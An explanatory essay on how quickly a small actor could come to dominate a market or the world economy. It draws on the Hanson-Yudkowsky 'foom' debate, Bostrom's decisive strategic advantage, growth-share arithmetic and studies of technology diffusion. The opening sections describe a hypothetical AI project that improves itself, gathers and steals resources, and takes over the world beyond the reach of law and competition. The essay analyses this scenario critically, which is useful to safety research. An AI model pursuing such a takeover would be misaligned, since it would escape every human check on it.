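# How fast can a previously small actor come to dominate a market or an economy?

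## The question and why it is asked

A local explosion, often called "foom", is a hypothetical event in which one small artificial intelligence (AI) project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within a short time. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it unlikely, described in 2017 how it would unfold over hours to months. A small team builds an AI system, and their combined resources and abilities are tiny by global standards. The team then finds a discrete change to the system's architecture that greatly improves it. The improved system helps the team quickly find several more such changes, while everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Eventually the system outperforms the rest of the world combined on at least one key task. Hanson suggested that this task could be stealing resources while keeping others from stealing them back, or innovating,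 by which he meant getting better at a wide range of mental work. The project uses this advantage to gather resources until it has in effect taken over the world.

A person can expect machines to become far smarter than people soon, and the world economy to grow many times faster as a result, and still expect the gains to spread over many firms and countries. It is a further claim that a project that starts small will pull ahead of all the others combined. That claim is about relative growth, so the history of newcomers (actors whose share is small at the start) among firms, armies and states bears on it. Hanson also explained that the answer matters because law, competition, social norms and politics keep organizations in check today, and a project stronger than everyone else combined could ignore them. Safety would then depend much more on how its makers had designed it at the start.

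The dispute began in late 2008 as a series of blog posts between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. On December 10, 2008, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's view as one AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week, and guessed that this meant growth in capability of more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, except perhaps for the tail end of the process. He said it would take some years to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, then more after that. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. The speeds at issue therefore run from hours to about two years, and a company that needed thirty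 years to conquer its market is slow by this standard.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom renewed the dispute with the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which treats a takeover by a single project as a serious possibility and calls the winner's position a "decisive strategic advantage". The term has since moved into policy writing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a current doctrine that sufficiently advanced AI will yield new weapons and other technologies that its owner can use to gain such an advantage. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, in which a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves explosively. The leader in this kind of writing tends to be a great power or a coalition of states, which is already large. Hanson's scenario requires a greater rise, since its winner starts out tiny.

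### Three meanings of "dominate"

Dominating can mean holding most of one product market, producing most of an economy's output, or being able to impose one's will on everyone. More than half of the total is a workable threshold for a market or an economy, but power over everyone has no such obvious measure.

Remington Rand made the first sale of a mainframe computer in 1951, a Univac for the US Census Bureau. IBM entered the market in 1953 with a sale to the research facility at Los Alamos and dominated it by 1955, as Golder and Tellis (1993) recount in *Pioneer Advantage*. Two years is very fast, but the market was new and small, and IBM, already a large maker of office machines, was new only to mainframes. Dominating mainframes gave it no control over farming or steel, let alone over the US government. Standard Oil was far larger in its day, but it too dominated a single market, oil refining,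 and not the American economy.

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary example of a firm that could come to dominate an economy's output. UberTool Corp spends millions on a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and stays closed until its costs are so low that it could "enter and dominate most industries." It is easy to underestimate how much a firm would have to grow to do this. In 2014 Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, and its session on this subject, *Superintelligence 7*, included some rough calculations. One participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that such a rise would still leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that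 a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion, which is well under half of what the world produces in a year.

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage falls under the third meaning. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the definition as the "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination" and adds that the holder must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. It is doubtful that anyone has ever held such an advantage. The usual candidate is the United States in the short period when it alone had atomic bombs. In Grace's reading group, one participant argued that the US could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing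 much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the US could have dominated the world, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

Producing most of an economy's output does not necessarily give a firm power over everyone. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets by force than the firm would be to seize the assets of others. An actor might also gain that power without a large share of output. Another participant pointed out that controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough, and armies account for a small part of what the world produces. Evidence about market shares is therefore relevant to a world takeover only when combined with a reason why customers, rivals and governments could not stop the dominant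 actor.

### Reference classes and base rates

One way to judge a claim about an unprecedented project is to set its details aside and look at how similar projects turned out. Psychologists call this the outside view, while the inside view works from the details of the project itself. The similar projects, including those that failed, form the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the base rate. In an example from the discussion site LessWrong, someone who completes 20% of a project per day expects to finish in five days, which is the inside view. If all their earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside view gives an estimate of 30 days.

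Daniel Kahneman, who developed the two terms with Amos Tversky, had learned the difference from a failure. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members each wrote down how much longer they would need, and their guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. About 40% had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years, and the expert rated Kahneman's team slightly below their average. The expert had known all this and had still guessed about two years. The book took eight more years, and nobody used it. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class of comparable cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that one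 adjusts from there. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) write that decision makers generally neglect such statistics and tend to treat each problem as unique.

It is hard to choose the right class of firms for a base rate. *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (Guzman and Stern, 2016) estimates the chance that a new US company reaches a stock market listing or a high-value acquisition. It finds that this chance varies greatly between companies and is predictable from characteristics visible at or near the founding. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 new firms grow very large, a rate of 0.1%. If 500 of the firms show promising traits at the start and eight of the ten winners are among them, the rate is 1.6% for promising firms and about 0.02% for the others. All three numbers are correct base rates, but a forecaster who picks the wrong class can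 be off by a factor of about 80. Narrowing the class helps, but leaves fewer cases to count.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over which class of past events it belongs to. In a 2011 in-person debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, Yudkowsky asked whether the next big thing would look more like the rise of human intelligence or the Industrial Revolution. Hanson listed three comparable disruptions: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky had earlier wanted to include the origin of life, and thought that farming set too low a standard. Three or four events are too few to give a usable frequency, whichever ones belong in the class. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011, when he said that pretty much all of this was reasoning from one sample.

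### Studying only the winners

Selection on the outcome also distorts a base rate. If the list of cases leaves out actors that failed or grew slowly, success looks more common and quicker than it is.

Golder and Tellis used data to test a belief, widespread in marketing research around 1990, that the first firm to sell a new kind of product tends to keep a large share of the market. Earlier studies relied mainly on two databases of surviving businesses, in which one informant at each business reported when it had entered the market. In one database, 52% of the firms described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, many written when each product was new, to work out who had sold it first. They could do this in detail for 36 product categories.

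| Market pioneers | Golder and Tellis | Older databases |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | left out |
| Mean market share, failures counted as zero | 10% | not available |
| Mean market share, survivors only | 19% | about 30% |
| Still market leader | 11% | almost half |

Leaving out the failures raises the mean share from 10% to 19%. Golder and Tellis attribute the remaining gap to differences in definition and measurement, and suspect that many successful firms were mistaken for pioneers. Many people thought Miller Lite was the first light beer, for example, but Trommer's Red Letter had entered the market 14 years earlier. Their own samples show the same effect. The true pioneers' mean share was 21% in seven categories chosen because each had a widely acknowledged pioneer, and 6% in 17 categories of recent consumer goods. The study is small, and being first is not the same as starting small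 and growing large, so its percentages do not apply to newcomers in general. The size of the error, a factor of three for market share and about four for leadership, does carry over.

Estimates of speed can be biased in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 newcomers enter their markets in the same year and ten eventually dominate, three within five years and seven after about twenty. Then 1% of the newcomers succeed, and 0.3% succeed within five years. Someone who looks only at the winners after ten years finds the three fast ones and concludes that dominance takes less than five years. Looking only at winners can also mislead people about which methods work. If 100 firms each stake everything on one product, and ten become giants while 90 close, someone who studies only the giants will conclude that staking everything on one product is a good strategy.

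The 2008 exchange includes a case of the kind that such studies miss. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that, much like UberTool, built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. A history of takeovers would leave the team out, but a base rate for self-improving projects has to include it.

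### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The arithmetic of growing shares avoids these problems because it uses no sample. We can calculate how long a newcomer would take to pass a one-half share from its starting share and the difference between its growth rate and that of everyone else. We can also calculate how fast it would have to grow to get there in months, but not whether any real project could grow at that rate.

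Research on how technologies spread and how soon rivals copy them helps estimate how long an innovator will have no competitors. Most of this research covers inventions that were eventually adopted, and often the innovator sold them, so rivals could take them apart. It is therefore a weaker guide to a project that keeps its methods secret and uses them only internally.

Statistics on whole populations of firms come closest to a true base rate, provided they include the firms that closed. They are good for ordinary questions, such as how often a small company grows tenfold in five years, but not for questions about extreme outcomes. If none of 300 comparable firms has ever achieved an outcome, we can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, and 1% would be a high rate for something as consequential as a world takeover.

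Unlike the statistics, histories of companies and conquests describe how the winner got ahead, who resisted, and why the resistance failed. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a given speed is possible, but it can't show how often such things happen, since historians mostly write about a small force because it won.

Figures on nations' shares of world output include countries whose share fell as well as those whose share rose, and they cover the largest scale on record. But they include only a handful of major rises, and the older output figures are reconstructions. A country's share can also grow because its population grows or its borders move, and neither has an obvious counterpart in a small team with a better machine.

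## The arithmetic of rising from a small share to dominance

A newcomer gains share only if it grows faster than the rest of the market. A firm that doubles its sales in a year still loses share if its competitors' combined sales triple. The relation between growth and share is exact and takes a few lines to derive.

### From growth rates to shares

Let N be the newcomer's size and R the size of everyone else combined, in the same unit, such as yearly sales. The newcomer's share is s = N/(N + R), and the others hold 1 − s. Dividing the first by the second cancels the total:

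s/(1 − s) = N/R

This ratio is the odds of the share. A newcomer's odds are 1 to 99 when it has 1% of a market and 1 to 1 when it has half.

Now suppose that the newcomer grows at a steady rate g and everyone else at a steady rate h. Both rates are continuously compounded, meaning that each is the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year. Tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and growth of 3% a year is a rate of 0.03. After t years N has grown by a factor of e^(gt) and R by a factor of e^(ht), so the odds have grown by a factor of e^((g−h)t). Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

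ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + (g − h)t

Here s₀ is the starting share. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the share, which rises each year by g − h, the growth gap. The time needed to go from s₀ to a later share s₁ is therefore the difference in log-odds divided by the growth gap:

T = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] / (g − h)

To go from a 1% share to 50%, a newcomer has to raise its log-odds from −4.60 to zero. With a growth gap of 0.10 a year, that takes 46 years. If the newcomer triples every year while the rest grow by 3%, the gap is 1.07 and the rise takes about 4.3 years.

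| Starting share | Log-odds to gain | Time to 50%, gap of 0.10 a year | Time to 50%, tripling yearly against 3% | Time to 50%, odds doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 46 years | 4.3 years | 7 weeks |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 92 years | 8.6 years | 13 weeks |
| One millionth | 13.8 | 138 years | 12.9 years | 20 weeks |
| One hundred-millionth | 18.4 | 184 years | 17.2 years | 27 weeks |

How long a newcomer takes to become dominant depends much more on how much faster it grows than its rivals than on its starting share. Halving the gap in growth rates doubles the time. Starting a million times smaller, with a share of one hundred-millionth instead of 1%, only quadruples it.

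The last row is close to the scenario that Hanson described. One hundred-millionth of world output is roughly a million dollars a year, which would pay for a very small team. To produce half of the world's output within six months, the team would have to double its output relative to everyone else's about every week, 27 times. Over the two years allowed in Yudkowsky's argument, it would have to double about every four weeks. Over thirty years, the ratio would have to grow by about 85% a year.

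### The replicator equation

The same relation gives the speed of the rise at each moment:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g − h)

The right-hand side also equals s times the difference between the newcomer's growth rate and the share-weighted average growth rate of all parties. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how a type that reproduces faster than average spreads through a population. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives it in one step for two kinds of trading behavior, from the assumption that each grows in proportion to its present size. The chemist Manfred Eigen used an equation of this form in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, point out that a 1970s model of competing technologies, developed independently, uses almost the same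 equation.

The factor s(1 − s) makes the early part of a rise look slow. With a growth gap of 0.10, a newcomer with 1% of the market gains about 0.1 percentage points in a year, while one with 50% gains 2.5 points. The newcomer that triples every year goes from 1% to 2.9% after one year, then to 7.9%, 20% and 42%. In the six-month scenario, the project has about one ten-thousandth of world output after three months and about 4% with one month left. Rivals and governments that watched only its share would have little time to react.

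This arithmetic is not evidence about how the world works. *Levels of structural change* (2020), which applies the replicator equation to firms' shares of an economy, notes that nobody can observe a firm's "relative fitness" directly. Saying that it equals the growth of the firm's share is therefore true by definition. The equation becomes a claim about the world only when someone adds that the growth gap stays constant, or that something measurable, such as productivity, determines it.

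### How well a constant gap fits past cases

In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) modelled how new technologies replace old ones. In their model, the log-odds of the new technology's share rise in a straight line, and the share itself follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic. They reported that the model fitted the data "remarkably well" in a wide variety of cases. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) shows that a constant advantage in the replicator equation yields exactly this logistic curve.

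*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) lists 17 of these substitutions with their "takeover times", the time the new technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The log-odds rise by ln 81, or 4.39, in that time, which is nearly as much as they rise between 1% and 50%. Dividing 4.39 by the takeover time gives the growth gap.

| New technology and the one it replaced | Takeover time (years) | Growth gap per year |
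|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 0.08 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 0.08 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide for lead and zinc paint pigments | 26 | 0.17 |
| Plastic for other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 0.22 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 0.42 |
| Detergent for soap, United States | 8.75 | 0.50 |
| Detergent for soap, Japan | 8.25 | 0.53 |

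The median of the 17 takeover times is 26 years, and the shortest is just over eight. Peterka and Fleck describe the straight-line fit as extraordinarily precise. The main outlier was synthetic rubber, whose share departed from the straight line during the Second World War because of a large effort to replace natural rubber. Each newcomer is a technology that many competing firms may sell, so a single firm's rise could take more or less time.

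Like the older studies of market pioneers, Fisher and Pry's sample leaves out failures. Every entry has a takeover time, so the list contains no challenger that had stalled or died out, as the airship did in competition with the airplane. They also included a forecast that plastics would be halfway to replacing metal in cars by 1981, but cars are still mostly metal.

In a larger test, on energy, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) examined about 300 cases, from the whole world down to single electricity systems, and reported a consistently good fit. Curves for world energy fitted only to data from 1900 to 1920 still matched the following decades closely, although the one for natural gas was off by about 7% after fifty years. A new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of world use, which implies a growth gap of just 0.046 a year. No new source rose above 60% to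 70% of the market, because newer sources were already growing.

The match did not last. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, extended the data to 2020 and concluded that the model's account of world energy is "unquestionably no longer valid." Coal and natural gas had begun to depart from their lines in the mid-1960s. Supporters of the model dismissed these departures as temporary, but the departures grew. Modis still uses the method, and recovers mostly straight lines from 1965 onward by treating coal and oil as one competitor and wind, solar and similar sources as another. Regrouping the competitors after seeing the data makes straight lines easier to find, so this result supports the model less than it seems to. A century of good fit was not enough to show that the growth gaps would stay constant.

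Fisher and Pry assumed that a substitution that gets past a few percent runs to completion, but warned that "locked" parts of a market could stop it short. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka write that the model's forecasts tend to be too high, and describe a variant by A. W. Blackman that sets a ceiling F on the new technology's share and replaces s/(1 − s) with s/(F − s). With a ceiling of 60% and an initial growth gap of 0.10, the rise from 1% to 50% takes 57 years, compared with 46 without a ceiling. With a ceiling below 50%, the newcomer never dominates, however fast it grows at first.

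### Where a constant gap could come from

Peterka and Fleck's volume contains an economic explanation, which Peterka worked out, for why a growth gap might hold steady. Suppose that each producer pays for its expansion out of its own profits. If the market price is p, producer i's cost per unit is c_i, and adding one unit of yearly output takes a investment of α, then producer i grows at the rate (p − c_i)/α. If α is the same for both producers, subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels the price:

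growth gap = (rival's unit cost − newcomer's unit cost) / α

A newcomer that can make a product for $10 less than its rivals, and needs $100 of equipment for each unit of yearly output, has a growth gap of 0.10 a year. The market price can swing widely without affecting the gap, which helps explain why shares tend to move more smoothly than total production. Costs can also fluctuate, because the change in share depends only on the average gap over the period. The result changes if the newcomer has to pay more to grow faster. With equipment still at $100 per unit, a newcomer that triples its output yearly while its rivals grow 3% would need a cost advantage of $107 per unit, which is possible only if its rivals' costs are at least that high.

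With outside money, a firm's growth need not depend on its current profits. Peterka notes that no technology can start from zero without such money, and that a large initial investment can speed up a substitution considerably. Investors who expect later profits can therefore give a newcomer a far larger lead in growth rate over its rivals than its current cost advantage would allow, though they can also fund the rivals.

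### When rivals catch up

A cost advantage lasts only until others match it, so a constant gap is a generous assumption for a newcomer whose lead comes from a discovery. Suppose instead that the gap starts at G and shrinks by a constant proportion each year as rivals learn, so that after t years it is G·e^(−kt), where k is the decay rate. Adding up the gap over all future time gives the most that the log-odds can ever rise:

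total gain in log-odds = G/k

A newcomer that starts with 1% of the market and triples yearly, while the others grow by 3%, has a lead of 1.07 in logarithmic growth rate. If that gap stayed constant, the newcomer would pass half of the market in its fifth year. If the gap instead halves every year, it decays at a rate of ln 2, or 0.69, and the newcomer's log-odds rise by a total of 1.07/0.69, or about 1.54. They would have to rise by 4.60 to reach half of the market. They settle at −3.05, which is a share of about 4.5%.

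| Time for the gap to halve | Share at which the newcomer levels off | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5% | never |
| 2 years | 18% | never |
| 3 years | 51% | about 22 years |
| 4 years | 83% | about 8 years |
| 5 years | 96% | about 6.5 years |

The outcome changes abruptly when the half-life is about three years. In general, the newcomer reaches its target only if the half-life of its gap is more than 69% of the time the rise would take with a constant gap. For the project that would go from one hundred-millionth to half of the world in six months, the threshold is a little over four months. A faster rise therefore gives rivals less time to catch up, and an advantage too short-lived for an ordinary company could last long enough for a project growing that fast.

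These numbers are only illustrative. The steady proportional decay is a simplifying assumption, and a realistic half-life would have to come from measurements of how quickly rivals copy. The gap might also shrink without vanishing. If the newcomer whose gap halves yearly kept a lasting gap of 0.02, it would still reach half of the market after about 150 years.

There is direct evidence that growth gaps shrink in markets where new products keep arriving. For *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017), Jin, Song and colleagues followed 3.6 million people in Northern Europe as they switched between 885 mobile phone models from 2006 to 2014. They also collected data on 126 car models, 2,672 smartphone apps and 6,399 scientific fields. If early growth gaps were constant, early growth would be exponential. In 74% to 99% of cases, depending on the data set, a power law fitted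 better, meaning the total grew in proportion to time raised to some fixed power. For flu outbreaks, exponential growth correctly fitted better under the same test, so the method does not seem to favor power laws.

Under a power law, the growth rate is inversely proportional to age, so a product that is twice as old grows half as fast. Jin and colleagues traced this to competition. Newer phones kept arriving at a steady pace, so the rate at which people switched to a given phone fell in inverse proportion to its age. If a product's odds grew as the square of its age, and it reached 1% of the market after six months, it would need about five years to reach half. Most phones would not get that far, since in the full model the number of users peaks and then declines. But this result applies to single products, and a firm that keeps releasing better ones can renew its advantage each time.

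### What the formula does not cover

The formula describes actors that grow by adding to what they have. A merger changes shares without any growth. For example, two firms with 30% each become one firm with 60% on the day they combine. Theft and conquest also differ from ordinary growth, because whatever the newcomer takes, the others lose. If an actor with 1% of the total seizes another 10% of it, its log-odds rise by 2.5 at once, which would take 25 years at a growth gap of 0.10. One can still calculate an average growth gap for such a history, but it doesn't predict when the next seizure will come or whether it will succeed.

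A newcomer can also change the size of the market or economy it is growing in. When detergents spread in Japan, soap production kept growing from 1950 to 1957 because demand was rising fast enough for both. Established producers in such a market can lose share for years without losing sales, so they may have less reason to fight back. In a whole economy, a growing firm buys from suppliers and sells to customers, and their growth narrows the gap between the firm's growth rate and that of the rest of the economy. This effect is negligible while the firm is tiny and becomes important as the firm nears half of the economy.

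Finally, the growth gap may widen as the newcomer gets bigger, for example if it can use its gains to improve its methods. The log-odds would then curve upward instead of following a straight line, and a calculation from the newcomer's early growth would overestimate the time it needs to become dominant.

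## How long new technologies take to spread

A newcomer that sells a product can grow only as fast as customers take it up. Economists have measured the spread of technologies among their users, which they call diffusion, since the 1950s on farms, in factories and across countries. Their results show how much faster a better technology tends to grow than an older one, and what limits that gap.

### Farms and firms

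Hybrid corn grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing genetically unlike plants, and it yields 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. US farmers switched to it between the 1930s and the 1950s, but some regions started more than a decade before others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain the differences, and began by fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling to each area:

ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt

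Here P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids after t years, K is the ceiling, and b is the slope. Where the ceiling is 100%, b is the growth rate of hybrid acreage minus that of ordinary corn acreage. The data came from 132 districts in 31 states. According to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey 2020), the curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in every district.

Much of the delay in the spread of hybrid corn came before farmers could buy suitable seed. Breeders had known a workable method since 1918, but they had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt, the Midwestern states around Iowa, in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. Griliches explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that seed producers went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits.

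How fast farmers switched also depended on profit. Hybrid corn raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre. A 20% improvement adds ten bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only four to an acre that yields 20. High-yield areas switched faster. The slope measures this speed, and a slope of 1.00 means that an area went from 12% to 88% hybrid corn in four years, while a slope of 0.5 means that it took eight. High-yield areas also ended up with a larger share of hybrid corn. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, while western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had leveled off at 30 to 60%.

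Poor farmers usually had poor land, so it is hard to tell whether poverty or low profits slowed the adoption of hybrid corn. Griliches pointed to the western edge of the Corn Belt as an exception. Farmers there were not especially poor, but their land was bad for corn, and they switched slowly.

Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) followed twelve important innovations in the coal, iron and steel, brewing, and railroad industries. All but one required heavy new equipment. Stokey reports that it took an average of 7.8 years for half of the larger firms to adopt an innovation, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years. In many cases the whole process took twenty years or more. All twelve innovations eventually reached every larger firm in their industries, so the sample, like Fisher and Pry's, contains no failures.

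Mansfield scored an innovation's profitability by dividing the payback period that firms in the industry normally demanded by the one they reported for the innovation. A machine that pays for itself in two years when firms demand four scores 2. Each additional point raised the yearly slope of the adoption curve by 0.53, while a larger investment relative to the firm's assets lowered it. At a slope of 0.53, an innovation takes almost nine years to spread from 1% to 50% of firms. The fit had a correlation of 0.997, but this is weaker evidence than it would be with more cases, because he fitted six coefficients to only twelve.

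A firm counted as an adopter once it had installed its first machine, but replacing the rest could take much longer. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* describes Mansfield's later study of 30 railroads that switched to diesel locomotives. More than 70% of them took over eight years to finish, and 10% took over 14.

### Countries

International comparisons show longer delays. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

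Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They also separated when a technology arrives from how much people use it. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, a technology's use follows a curve of roughly the same shape in every country. The curve is further to the right where the technology arrived later, and lower where people use it less even after many years.

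| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

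The last column adjusts for countries' incomes and for when each technology arrived. Technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as they reach rich ones, but the gap in use between rich and poor countries is wider for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. A company can therefore have customers in a hundred countries within a few years of its launch and still sell very little in most of them.

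Comin and Mestieri estimate the lags from the bend in each curve, because growth is fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows. The method fails where the data begin too late to include the bend, and only 65% of the combinations of country and technology gave usable results. Part of the apparent acceleration may also arise because newer technologies have had less time to show long lags. Data collected before 2017 can't show a fifty-year lag for a technology invented in 1983, and countries that had not yet adopted it are missing from the average. The fall from 130 years to six is too large for this to explain all of it.

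### Why the curves are S-shaped

One explanation is contagion. People learn about a product from those who already have it, so sales are slow while there are few owners, speed up as owners multiply, and slow again when hardly anyone is left to persuade. The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave this idea its best-known form in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and tested it on eleven durable consumer goods. Let F be the share of all eventual buyers who have already bought, and f the rate at which new buyers are added. The equation, as it stands in *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, is

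f/(1 − F) = p + qF

The left-hand side is the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product does so now. The coefficient p measures influences from outside, such as advertising, and q measures the influence of earlier buyers. Bass called q the coefficient of imitation, meaning imitation among customers and not copying by rival makers. Since f is the same as dF/dt, the equation can also be written as

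dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

If p is zero, this is the logistic curve again, with a growth gap of q. Otherwise, solving the equation gives the time until half of the eventual buyers have bought:

T = ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q)

*Product Adoption and Diffusion* lists average values of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q in developed countries. With these values, about 0.1% of eventual buyers buy in the first year, and half have bought after 12 years. Raising p to 0.03, the top of the listed range, cuts the 12 years to five and a half. Heavy promotion at the start can thus save years, mostly by shortening the period in which hardly anyone owns the product.

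An S-shaped curve can also arise without contagion, even if everyone knows about the technology from the start, when adoption becomes profitable at different times for different users. Suppose a harvesting machine costs $400 a year to own and saves $2 an acre. It is profitable on farms of more than 200 acres. If its cost falls to $200 a year, it is profitable on farms of more than 100 acres. Where a few farms are very large, most are mid-sized and a few are tiny, a steady fall in cost brings in a few buyers, then many, then a few again.

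The history of the tractor fits this second account. US manufacturers introduced tractors around 1910, and the quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in that decade. Stokey summarizes Manuelli and Seshadri's 2014 explanation of this long-standing puzzle. Tractors save labor, so farmers had less reason to buy them while farm wages were flat, as they were until the mid-1930s. Wages then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War, and tractors quickly replaced horses. Once Manuelli and Seshadri counted all the costs of tractors and horses, including the wages of the workers who used them, farmers' behavior looked sensible throughout.

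A sudden large improvement in a technology can make adoption profitable for almost everyone at once, so use can jump if profitability sets the pace. If contagion does, even a technology with a very large advantage has to wait for people to hear about it. Metcalfe argues that the shape of an adoption curve is not enough to tell which process produced it. Both can also operate together. Hybrid corn spread fastest where it was most profitable, but almost no Iowa farmer planted it on all his land the first time he tried it, because farmers doubted the new seed and wanted to see the results.

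Metcalfe adds two complications, either of which narrows the growth gap between the new technology and the old one. The makers of the new technology may be unable to expand production fast enough to meet demand. The makers of the old technology may also improve it once they have a competitor, as shipbuilders did with sailing ships after steamships appeared.

### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

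Some technologies benefit their users only after those users have changed many other things. The economic historian Paul David made the electrification of American factories the standard example. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the change from steam and water power to electric motors to between 1880 and 1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity supplied just over 50% of the power in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

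In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Factory owners at first installed electric motors that each turned a section of shafting and drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the work as they were. Larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Without the heavy shafts, the building could be light and single-story. Managers could line up the machines in the order of the work and rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

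An owner usually needed a new factory to get these savings. Scrapping an old one that still worked made no financial sense, so most owners waited. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, and in the 1920s conditions favored investment in new plants. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups.

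Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to new factories combined with a more stable, better-paid workforce. How much electricity itself contributed is therefore uncertain, though the reason for the delay is well established.

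A newcomer has no old factory to write off, so it can design its whole operation around the new technology from the start, while established firms wait for their equipment to wear out. But it still has to pay for the new plant and find people who know how to run it.

### Generative AI so far

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has spread quickly. In August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults were using it. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the study behind these figures in an essay on AI as a "normal technology", and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes it in its reply.

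Most of these people used it rarely. The same study estimated that 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours involved generative AI, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which at both ends of the range implies a 25% gain during the hours when people used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the comparison with personal computers is also uneven, since a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot.

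Even fewer companies have changed enough for the effect to show in their profits. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. This measures reorganization only indirectly, since a company can reorganize without earning more. By contrast, in trials of single tasks that the paper lists, call center workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers finished tasks 56% faster. Such gains for individuals, with little effect on company earnings, are what one would expect while companies are still adding AI to old ways of working, as factories did with their first motors.

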